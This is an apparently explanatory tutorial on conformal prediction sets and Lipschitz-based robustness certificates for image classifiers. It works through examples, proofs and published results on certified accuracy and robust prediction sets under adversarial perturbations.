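Empty sets also appear when the model is more accurate than the coverage target requires. On the sensorless-drive data in the table above, LAC sets averaged 0.91 labels, so at least 9% were empty. The forest would have met the 90% target by always returning its top label, but calibration lowered the threshold until about a tenth of the true labels scored above it. A smaller α would remove many of these empty sets.

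The credibility of an input is the largest p-value of any label, and it shows how close the prediction set is to being empty. The cat image in the earlier example has a credibility of 0.35. A low credibility means even the best label fits worse than most calibration examples.

Frequent empty sets can also show that new data differ from the calibration data. Every empty set is an error, so exchangeable data produce them with probability at most α. If a system with α = 0.1 and a large calibration set returned empty sets for a quarter of a hospital's new scans, the scans would almost certainly have changed in some way. The hospital could notice this without any true labels. Filling every empty set with the model's top label keeps the coverage guarantee but, as Chau and colleagues point out, removes the warning.

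### What a single error level discards

A prediction set at a single error level α shows only which labels have p-values above α, not how far above. The first image below is from the earlier example, and the second uses the same network and the same 19 calibration scores.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in cat, dog, fox, wolf | 0.62, 0.30, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.02, 0.01 |
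| p-values | 0.35, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Set at α = 0.1 | {cat, dog} | {cat, dog} |
| Second-largest p-value | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Sum of all p-values but the largest | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Average log₂ of set size over all α | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Both sets have two labels, but the network scores cat clearly highest in the first image and scores cat and dog almost equally in the second. Chau and colleagues studied the summaries in the last three rows, which use all the p-values and are all higher for the second image. The second-largest p-value is the error level at which the set shrinks to one label or none. The last row averages the base-2 logarithm of the set size over all error levels from 0 to 1, counting empty sets as one label. For the first image, the set has four labels up to α = 0.05 and two from there to 0.15, so the average is 0.05 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20.

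Chau and colleagues connect these summaries to credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. They raise the largest p-value to 1, and their credal set contains all distributions that give each group of labels a probability no greater than the largest p-value in that group. The second-largest p-value is then the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions in the set give the same event.

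They tested the summaries on selective prediction, where a system declines to answer on the inputs it ranks as most uncertain. The table gives the accuracy on the remaining inputs with the LAC score, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 90%.

| Ranking by | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, best of three error levels | 86.1% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
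| Average log₂ size over all α | 87.3% | 97.8% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| Second-largest p-value | 86.3% | 97.7% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| Network's top confidence | 87.3% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 86.9% |

The average over all error levels did better than set size on every dataset, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but the network's top confidence did about as well as the average on two of the four. When Chau and colleagues replaced LAC with APS or either of two variants of it, top confidence outperformed all five summaries they tried, in all seven test conditions. The full list of p-values is thus a better guide than the size of one set, but someone who can see the network's confidences may not need it for this purpose.

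Set size did much worse than the average over all error levels at detecting unfamiliar images. Chau and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and measured how often a random CIFAR-100 image ranked as more uncertain than a random CIFAR-10 image. The average scored 86%. Set size at α = 0.1, with empty sets filled, scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing, because every set contained one label.

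In regression, p-values alone can't separate easy inputs from hard ones. With the absolute residual as the score, the p-value of a candidate value y depends only on its distance from the prediction f(x), so every input has the same curve of p-values, centred on its own prediction. Chau and colleagues prove more generally that if the score can take every value from the smallest calibration score upwards, the p-values take the same n + 1 levels at every input. Any fixed summary of those levels is then the same for every input. Scores from conformalized quantile regression often meet this condition. The widths of the intervals may still differ between inputs, so a user who wants to compare uncertainty should look at the widths instead.

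### Favouring single answers

In many applications, a set with several labels goes to a person for review, so the number of such sets matters more than their average size. Wang and colleagues designed a score for this purpose. It aims to make

P(|C(X)| > 1) + λ E|C(X)|

as small as possible at the required coverage. The user chooses λ on separate tuning data.

In this objective, the first label in a set adds a penalty of λ, the second adds 1 + λ, and each further label adds λ. Because the second label adds the largest penalty, sets tend to jump from one label to several. In one ten-class example, the set grows directly from one label to seven. As λ increases, the method approaches LAC. At λ = 0, every set contains either only the top label or all the labels.

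These are the results for the 152-layer network on ImageNet, with 95% coverage.

| Score | Average size | Sets with more than one label |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| New score, tuned λ | 2.48 | 37.0% |
| New score, λ = 0 | 249 | 24.9% |

The tuned version reduces the number of reviews by about a fifth but makes the sets slightly larger on average. On microscope images of kidney cells, it cut the share of sets with more than one label from 79% to 64%, while the average set size rose from 2.65 to 2.85.

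With λ = 0, a set with all 1,000 labels doesn't help a reviewer, because it rules nothing out. Such a set always contains the correct label, so all the errors occur among the 75% of photographs with a single answer. About 6.7% of those answers are wrong, although the overall error rate is 5%.

### People who decide with prediction sets

Jesse Cresswell and colleagues reported in 2024 that conformal prediction sets improve human decision making. Gao and colleagues note that a set of two labels and a set of eight can both be valid at the same coverage level, but the larger set leaves a reviewer with much more work. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether decisions are fair when one group of people tends to receive larger sets than another.

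Comparing average prediction set sizes between groups can be misleading. Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, A and B, and two types of scan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average size for routine scans | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Average size for complex scans | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Share of routine scans | 90% | 50% |
| Average size for all scans | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Group A has larger sets for both types of scan but smaller sets overall, because most of its scans are routine. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining subgroups reverses a comparison that holds within each one.

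Gao and colleagues correct for the difference in composition by reweighting the patients. For each type of scan, they would estimate the probability e that it comes from group A. They would then give scans from group A the weight 1 − e and scans from group B the weight e, which makes the mix of scans the same in both groups. In this example, 79% of the weight in each group falls on routine scans, and the averages become 3.0 for group A and 2.8 for group B. The prediction sets don't change, but for the same mix of scans, group A's reviewers have slightly more labels to consider.

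## The Lipschitz constant and the certificates it gives

Prediction sets fail under attack because a small change to an input can greatly change the scores of its labels. A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a network's outputs can change, so it also bounds how far an attacker can move the scores. This bound gives a pointwise certificate that takes one pass through the network to compute.

### Global and local constants

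A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) reserves the term "Lipschitz constant" for the smallest such L, but any proven upper bound on it is enough for a certificate. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, while the exponential function has none because its slope grows without limit.

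The constant depends on how one measures distance. The earlier example of a score that adds up 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.1, has a constant of about 5.5 for Euclidean distance. Under the maximum norm, which measures the largest change to a pixel value, the constant is 307. If every pixel value shifts by 0.004, the Euclidean distance is 0.22 and the maximum-norm distance is 0.004, so both constants limit the change in the score to about 1.2.

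The inequality above covers every pair of inputs, so its constant is global. A local constant covers only pairs within some region, such as the inputs within ε of one photograph. The function x² has no global constant, but between −1 and 1 it has a local constant of 2. Local constants are never larger than the global one and can be much smaller, but a user has to compute one for each new input.

### From a constant to a certificate

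Suppose every logit of a classifier is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it has constant 1. If an input moves by at most ε, the largest logit can fall by at most ε and any other logit can rise by at most ε. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε, so the predicted label can't change as long as

ε < (largest logit − second-largest logit) / 2.

If every logit has constant L, the divisor becomes 2L.

Many papers divide by √2·L instead, because their constant applies to the whole vector of logits. A perturbation of size ε then moves that vector by a Euclidean distance of at most Lε. Let a and b be the changes in the top logit and one of its rivals. Then a² + b² ≤ (Lε)², and since (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)², the gap changes by at most √2·Lε. In the worst case, the two logits change by Lε/√2 each, in opposite directions. If the constant applied to each logit separately, both could change by Lε,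 and the gap by 2Lε. Requiring the vector to be 1-Lipschitz is therefore a stronger condition than requiring each logit to be 1-Lipschitz, and it gives a radius 41% larger for the same gap.

Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of labels can give an even larger radius. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a check that bounds how fast the gap between the predicted label's score and each rival's score can change. The check certifies the input if every gap exceeds the constant for that pair times ε.

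In the earlier cat image example, suppose every logit is 1-Lipschitz and each confidence is sigmoid(logit/0.25). Inverting the sigmoid gives each logit as 0.25 × ln(confidence / (1 − confidence)).

| Label | Confidence | Logit | Half the gap to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.62 | 0.122 | – |
| dog | 0.30 | −0.212 | 0.167 |
| fox | 0.06 | −0.688 | 0.405 |
| wolf | 0.02 | −0.973 | 0.548 |

The certified radius is the smallest of the half-gaps, about 0.167. At ε = 0.25 the prediction has no certificate, because under the bound cat could fall to −0.128 and dog could rise to 0.038. Even a 1-Lipschitz logit vector would give a radius of only 0.236. However, neither fox nor wolf can overtake cat at ε = 0.25, so the top label must be either cat or dog.

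*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete. A certified prediction is always stable, but an uncertified one may be stable too, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

### Why the constant of an ordinary network is little help

Most networks alternate linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, with a non-linear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For a given pattern of positive and negative inputs to the ReLUs, the network acts as a single matrix, and the local constant is the largest factor by which that matrix stretches any vector. The global constant is the largest of these factors over all patterns that can occur. A network with 100 ReLU units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved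 in 2018 that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient for every network.

An easy upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch them by at most L₁L₂. But the product can be far above the true constant, because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer turns (a, b) into (2a, b/2) and the second turns (a, b) into (a/2, 2b). Each has constant 2, so the product is 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

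*CertViT* (2023) describes estimates based on semidefinite programming, a type of numerical optimisation, that are much tighter but practical only for small networks. Even a tighter estimate wouldn't give a large certified radius for a network that is highly sensitive. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues measured the gap between the true label's logit and the highest other logit as they altered one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the gap started at 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for that network on that image could have a larger radius. A 1-Lipschitz network certified the same image up to a radius of about 0.24.

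### How to build a 1-Lipschitz network

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound for the whole network is 1. A linear layer can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its weight matrix by the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. But the matrix then shrinks vectors in most other directions. According to *LipSSD* (2026), which applies these methods to object detection, small singular values also weaken the gradients used in training.

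Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Such a matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and the product bound is tight. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train orthogonal matrices.

- A penalty in the training loss can push each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, the definition of orthogonality. This gets close but guarantees nothing.
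- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so ordinary training can adjust θ freely.
- The training algorithm can move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The choice of non-linear function also matters. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it replaces negative numbers with zero, which shortens vectors. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort in 2019 as a replacement. It splits a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group in descending order, which preserves the vector's length. With groups of two, it can compute the absolute value of x exactly. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|. Stacks of ReLU layers under the same restrictions can't compute |x| without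 shrinking the gradient. Adding the layer's input back to its output removes this limitation. The resulting residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region, but nobody has proved the same for several outputs.

A small Lipschitz constant alone doesn't produce useful certificates, because the gaps between logits may be tiny. Designers therefore also change the training loss, commonly by subtracting an offset from the true label's logit before computing the loss. The network then reaches a low loss only if that logit exceeds every other logit by more than the offset. A typical offset is √2·Lε, the gap needed for a certificate at radius ε.

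### The cost in accuracy and training time

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network both labels correctly and certifies at the stated radius.

| Limit on the constant | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 36/255 |
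|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | – |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |

The limit on the Lipschitz constant matters during training because it restricts how confident the network can become. A loose limit lets the network reach a low loss with gaps that are small compared with its constant, whereas under a tight limit, correctly labelled images still contribute to the loss and training keeps widening their gaps. A limit of 1 was too tight here, since a limit of 4 did better on both measures. Rescaling the logits after training doesn't change the certified radius, because dividing them by 10 divides both the gap and the constant by 10.

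Certified accuracy can also be much lower than actual robustness. When Chiron and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, against the network with a limit of 128, it labelled 32.8% of images correctly at radius 0.5, even though it had almost no certificates at a radius less than a third as large. Stronger attacks might lower the figure, but most of the difference probably comes from a loose bound.

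Keeping the weights orthogonal also adds computation during training, especially for methods that rebuild every matrix at each step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly and approximates the computationally heavy part with a few extra matrix multiplications. On ImageNet, one pass through the training data took 8.9 minutes on eight H100 processors for its network with 1 billion parameters. BRONet, a 2025 design that uses a formula for orthogonal convolutions, took 10.5 minutes with only 86 million parameters. There is usually no extra computation after training, because engineers can store the finished matrices as ordinary weights, as Massena and colleagues point out.

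### Attention layers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, depend on attention layers, which replace each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of all the vectors. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between the vectors. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant in any of the usual norms.

The sequence 0, s, −s shows the problem. Without the trained weight matrices, the softmax uses plain products of these numbers. The first number's products are all 0, so its three weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. If the first number rises slightly, weight moves from −s to s. A larger s makes the weight move faster and makes each shift change the average more. The output changes at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3 per unit of input, which is 67 for s = 10, 6,667 for s = 100, and grows without limit as s increases.

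Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, such as images with limited pixel values, but the constant depends on the size of that set. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance and used the same weight matrix for both vectors being compared. The resulting layer has a finite constant over all inputs, but their bound on it in the Euclidean norm grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

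In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention and limited the weights throughout training. With a bound below 10, their transformer with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. They matched that accuracy only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful for certification. The network's actual behaviour was far from this worst case. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

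Hu and colleagues left out attention. Their network mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the features by one position. A shift with wrap-around only rearranges a vector's entries, so it preserves the vector's length exactly. *CertViT* tried to certify pre-trained vision transformers in 2023, but as of October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

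### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares BRONet with LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues. All radii are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
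| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

LipNeXt is better throughout, but it is several times larger. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both networks trained on additional images from a generative model. Without such images, a larger LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

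On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A second version, trained for larger changes, had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Averaging over random noise can certify more images. Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14 (about 36/255), but their method needed 2,000 passes through the network per image.

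### What a certificate leaves open

These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can change each by about two thirds of a step. Beyond the certified radius the label may change, and the certificate places no limit on how often it does.

A Euclidean certificate also gives weak protection under other norms. An attacker who can change every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which is over four times the largest radius in the table. Massena and colleagues note that their guarantees hold only for Euclidean distance.

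Ordinary changes in a scene can be even larger. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the full scale moves it by 2.8, about 20 times the radius 36/255, though a person would hardly notice. Rotating a photograph slightly or taking it through fog can also move it far outside any radius that current networks certify.

A certified label can also be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but computing it requires labelled test images, so it doesn't show whether the certified label of a new image is correct.

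Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray tested whether rounding could invalidate certificates from a formally verified certifier. For three normally trained networks, the search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. Murray then tampered with a network for handwritten digits by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps practically cancel, and the certificates stay the same. On a computer, adding such large numbers causes rounding errors big enough to change some predictions. The altered network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently.

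Computing the constant can introduce a related error. The usual method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Murray's certifier uses a method that approaches the value from above, and requires a wider gap between logits to allow for rounding. The certifier still takes only milliseconds per input.

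## Robust prediction sets built from a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how much an attacker can raise the true label's score. If the user subtracts that maximum increase from every label's score before comparing it with the threshold, the prediction set keeps its coverage on altered inputs. The set can be useful even when the top label has no certificate.

### Robust coverage

A method that returns the set C_ε has robust coverage if

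P(Y ∈ C_ε(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α

for every altered input X̃ that always lies within distance ε of the clean test input X. The attacker may know the network, the threshold and the true label, and may change each input differently. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, write the requirement as

P(Y ∈ C_ε(x̃) for every x̃ within ε of X) ≥ 1 − α.

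This requirement counts a single bad x̃ as a miss. Against an attacker who knows everything, it is no stricter than the other requirement, because that attacker will find a bad x̃ whenever there is one.

Returning every label would satisfy both, so the difficulty lies in keeping the sets small.

### The proof

Suppose that for every input x̃ and label y the user can compute a number s⁻(x̃, y) that is provably no larger than the score of y at any input within ε of x̃. Massena and colleagues call this a conservative score. The user calibrates on clean examples as usual, keeps the ordinary threshold q, and returns

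C_ε(x̃) = {y : s⁻(x̃, y) ≤ q}.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) gives a short proof from two premises that this set has robust coverage.

1. The clean example (X, Y) is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Its score s(X, Y) is therefore at most q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The clean input X lies within ε of the received input X̃. The lower bound therefore can't exceed the clean score: s⁻(X̃, Y) ≤ s(X, Y).

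Whenever the true label's clean score is at most q, the lower bound is too, so the robust set contains that label. The clean score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

The first premise concerns the clean input, which the user never sees. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that only this input has to be exchangeable with the calibration data. The altered input can be a pixel pattern that never occurs in clean photographs.

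The second premise relies on distance being symmetric. If x̃ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x̃, so a search within ε of the received input includes the clean one. Some alterations aren't symmetric. For example, if an attacker can delete up to three words from a text, the user must bound the score over every text made by adding up to three words to the received one.

The second premise holds for every label, not only the true one. The robust set for the altered input therefore contains the whole ordinary set for the clean input, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) note in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. Stronger guarantees for ordinary sets thus carry over to robust sets. For example, a slightly higher threshold gives coverage of at least 90% for nine calibration sets in ten, and separate thresholds for each group give coverage within groups.

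### When a premise fails

If the hospital buys a new scanner, the first premise can fail while the second still holds. The robust set for an altered scan still contains the ordinary set for the clean scan, but the ordinary sets may now miss the correct diagnosis more than 10% of the time. If they cover 80% of clean scans from the new machine, the robust sets cover at least 80% of scans under attack, but 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

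If an attacker exceeds ε, the second premise fails but the first still holds. With a Lipschitz score, the guarantee weakens gradually as the attack grows. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance and the attacker moves the input by ε′ > ε, a label stays in the robust set as long as its clean score was at most q − L(ε′ − ε). With L = 1, q = 0.71, ε = 0.25 and ε′ = 0.30, the only true labels newly at risk of dropping out are those with clean scores between 0.66 and 0.71.

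The proof also assumes that the calibration data are clean. An attacker who alters calibration images can lower their scores and therefore the threshold. If the user can bound the number of altered images, a Lipschitz bound gives the highest threshold that the clean images could have produced. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scores, q is the 18th score. Suppose an alteration can lower a score by at most 0.25. If the attacker may have altered one image, the clean threshold could have been as high as 0.90, because the image that scores 0.71 might originally have scored 0.96, which would make 0.90 the 18th score. If the attacker may have altered two images, the clean threshold could have been as high as 0.96.

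A few altered images matter much less when the calibration set is large. When Massena and colleagues used 4,750 CIFAR-10 calibration images and ε = 0.25, allowing for 50 altered images raised the average set size from 2.07 labels to 2.19. These sets protect only against altered calibration images, but a user can apply both corrections together.

### The lip-rcp method

Gendler and colleagues used random noise to limit how much an attack can raise a score. In lip-rcp, Massena and colleagues instead derive this limit from the network's Lipschitz constant.

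Suppose the network's outputs change by at most L_n per unit of distance in the input, and the score changes by at most L_s per unit of change in the outputs. Moving the input by ε then moves the outputs by at most L_n·ε and the score by at most L_n·L_s·ε. For any clean x within ε of the received x̃,

s(x̃, y) − L_n·L_s·ε ≤ s(x, y) ≤ s(x̃, y) + L_n·L_s·ε.

The left-hand side is a valid s⁻(x̃, y). Computing it takes one ordinary pass through the network and one subtraction per label.

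The score in lip-rcp is one minus a sigmoid confidence,

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((z_y − b)/T),

where z_y is the logit of label y, T is a temperature and b is a bias. At confidence p the sigmoid has slope p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4, so L_s = 1/(4T). Because this score depends on only one logit, it is enough that each logit separately has constant L_n. The last layer of the networks that Massena and colleagues use ensures this with L_n = 1.

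In the cat example, T is 0.25 and b is 0, so L_s = 1. With L_n = 1 and ε = 0.25, the user subtracts 0.25 from every score. Cat falls from 0.38 to 0.13, dog from 0.70 to 0.45, fox from 0.94 to 0.69 and wolf from 0.98 to 0.73. The threshold is 0.71, so the robust set is {cat, dog, fox}, compared with {cat, dog} without the correction.

The same method works for regression, although Massena and colleagues tested it only on classification. The absolute residual |y − f(x)| has L_s = 1, so the robust interval is f(x̃) ± (q + L_n·ε).

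### Correcting the calibration scores instead

A user can also leave the test scores unchanged and raise the calibration scores. Jeary and colleagues replace each calibration score with an upper bound on the true label's score over all inputs within ε, and take the threshold q⁺ from these raised scores. The highest score that an attacker could give the true label of the clean test example is exchangeable with the same worst-case scores for the calibration examples, so it is at most q⁺ with probability at least 1 − α. The observed score can't be higher than this worst case, so the same guarantee holds for it.

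For most certificates, the two corrections give different sets because the bounds are looser for some inputs than for others, but with a global Lipschitz constant they give the same sets. Every calibration score rises by 0.25, so their order stays the same and the 18th score moves from 0.71 to 0.96. Comparing the uncorrected scores with 0.96 is the same as comparing the lowered scores with 0.71. Only one correction is needed. Applying both would protect against changes of up to 2ε but make the sets larger.

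### A tighter bound at no extra cost

The additive bound uses the sigmoid's maximum slope for every label, but the sigmoid reaches that slope only at a confidence of 0.5. At fox's confidence of 0.06, the score changes by 0.23 per unit change in the logit, less than a quarter of the maximum rate.

Massena and colleagues therefore also give a version that moves the logit instead of the score. An attack can change the logit by at most L_n·ε, and the score falls as the logit rises, so the lowest possible clean score is at least

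1 − sigmoid((z_y + L_n·ε − b)/T).

The table compares the two bounds for the cat image. A label enters the set if its bound is at most 0.71.

| Label | Score of the received image | Additive bound | Bound from the shifted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| dog | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| fox | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| wolf | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Fox now scores 0.85 and stays out of the robust set, which is {cat, dog}, the same as the ordinary set. Both calculations use the same network, calibration images and ε, and both guarantee 90% coverage under attack.

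The tighter version is simple to describe in terms of logits. Let t be the logit at which the score equals q. Since the score always falls as the logit rises, t is the k-th largest of the true-label logits in the calibration set. The condition for including label y then becomes

z_y ≥ t − L_n·ε.

In the example, t is −0.224, so the robust set contains every label whose logit is at least −0.474. Cat (0.122) and dog (−0.212) qualify, but fox (−0.688) and wolf (−0.973) don't.

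The temperature and the bias no longer appear in this condition. They don't affect ordinary prediction sets either, because changing them doesn't alter the order of the scores. The temperature does matter with the additive bound, which adds a fixed amount to the threshold, because it changes how large that amount is relative to the differences between scores.

The next table shows the effect for the cat image, with ε = 0.25 and b = 0. The ordinary set is {cat, dog} at every temperature.

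| Bound | Added to the score threshold | Drop in the logit threshold | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, T = 0.1 | 0.625 | unlimited | all four labels |
| Additive, T = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.571 | cat, dog, fox |
| Additive, T = 1 | 0.0625 | 0.258 | cat, dog |
| Shifted logit, any T | – | 0.25 | cat, dog |

At T = 0.25, the additive bound gives a set large enough to withstand changes of up to 0.57, although the user asked for protection only up to 0.25. At T = 0.1, the new threshold is above 1, so every label enters the set. A high temperature makes the sigmoid almost straight over the range of logits that matter, which brings the additive bound close to the tighter one. Massena and colleagues list the temperature and the bias as settings that users of lip-rcp must choose, but this choice makes no difference with the shifted logit.

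To get smaller robust sets from the tighter bound at the same ε, a developer has to train a network whose true-label logits exceed the other logits by a larger margin relative to its Lipschitz constant.

### Sigmoid and softmax scores under attack

The softmax confidence in a label y depends on all the logits, so an attacker can change it by moving any of them. If each logit can move by up to L_n·ε, the confidence in y is highest when the logit of y rises by that amount and every other logit falls by it. Massena and colleagues use this case to bound the softmax score.

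The softmax bound allows for a larger change than the sigmoid bound. The odds of a label are its confidence divided by one minus its confidence. Raising one logit by L_n·ε multiplies the sigmoid odds by exp(L_n·ε/T). For the softmax, raising one logit and lowering all the others by the same amount multiplies the odds by exp(2·L_n·ε/T). In the example, the odds can rise by a factor of 2.7 with the sigmoid and 7.4 with the softmax. A real attack may be unable to move every logit in the worst direction at once, which would make the softmax bound too pessimistic.

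Massena and colleagues compared the scores on CIFAR-10 with a coverage target of 90%.

| | Softmax: average size | Sigmoid: average size | Softmax: coverage | Sigmoid: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets, 50-layer network | 1.088 | 1.144 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Robust sets at ε = 0.03, 1-Lipschitz network | 2.38 | 1.72 | 95.6% | 94.9% |

The order reverses for robust sets, with the softmax producing sets 38% larger than the sigmoid's. The doubled allowance in the exponent probably explains much of this, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Since the two rows come from different networks, the increase from 1.144 to 1.72 doesn't measure how much robustness alone enlarges the sets.

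### What the size of a robust set means

Unlike an ordinary set, a robust set also grows with ε, the network's Lipschitz constant and any slack in the bound. In the cat example, the picture was the same under both bounds but only one of them let fox into the set, so the three-label set is not a sign that the image might well show a fox. Massena and colleagues measured the same effect in experiments. On one 1-Lipschitz network at ε = 0.03, sets averaged 1.89 labels with lip-rcp and 2.30 with a bound based on random noise.

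A user can separate these influences for a single input by computing the set at several values of ε. The sets for the cat image grow as follows.

| Label | Enters with the shifted logit at | Enters with the additive bound at |
|---|---|---|
| cat | ε = 0 | ε = 0 |
| dog | ε = 0 | ε = 0 |
| fox | ε = 0.46 | ε = 0.23 |
| wolf | ε = 0.75 | ε = 0.27 |

The ordinary set also contains the labels present at ε = 0. Labels that enter at larger ε are included only to protect against altered inputs. The difference between the two columns comes from slack in the additive bound.

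Coverage well above the target on clean images is weaker evidence that the bound is loose. The robust sets in the CIFAR-10 experiment covered about 95% of test images, above the 90% target, but even a perfectly tight bound could produce this excess because the user can't tell which inputs are clean and has to add the extra labels to all of them. Measuring coverage under attack would be more informative. If an attack lowered coverage to about 90%, the sets could not be made much smaller. If coverage stayed at 95%, either the bound would be loose or the attack would be too weak.

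With many classes, robust sets can be too large for a person to practically review. On ImageNet at ε = 0.02, lip-rcp returned an average of 111 of the 1,000 labels, with 97.4% coverage. A set of that size still rules out nearly 90% of the labels, which may be enough for an automatic system that only needs to exclude a few dangerous ones.

### Informative sets without a certificate

At ε = 0.25 the cat prediction has no certificate, so a system that uses only pointwise certificates would have to decline to answer. The robust set {cat, dog} still excludes fox and wolf, and the method's sets include the true label at least 90% of the time under attack.

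A certificate depends on the gap between the two largest logits, while a robust set depends on how each logit compares with a fixed threshold, so an input can do well on one and badly on the other. Each row below describes a possible image with two relevant labels, again with ε = 0.25 and a logit threshold of −0.474.

| Logits of cat and dog | Certified radius | Top label certified? | Robust set |
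|---|---|---|---|
| 0.122 and −0.212 | 0.167 | no | {cat, dog} |
| 0.60 and −0.10 | 0.35 | yes | {cat, dog} |
| −0.45 and −0.48 | 0.015 | no | {cat} |

In the second row, no permitted change to the image can make dog the network's top label. The robust set still includes dog because true labels in the calibration data sometimes had logits this low. In the third row, the set has only one label, but a tiny change could make dog the top label.

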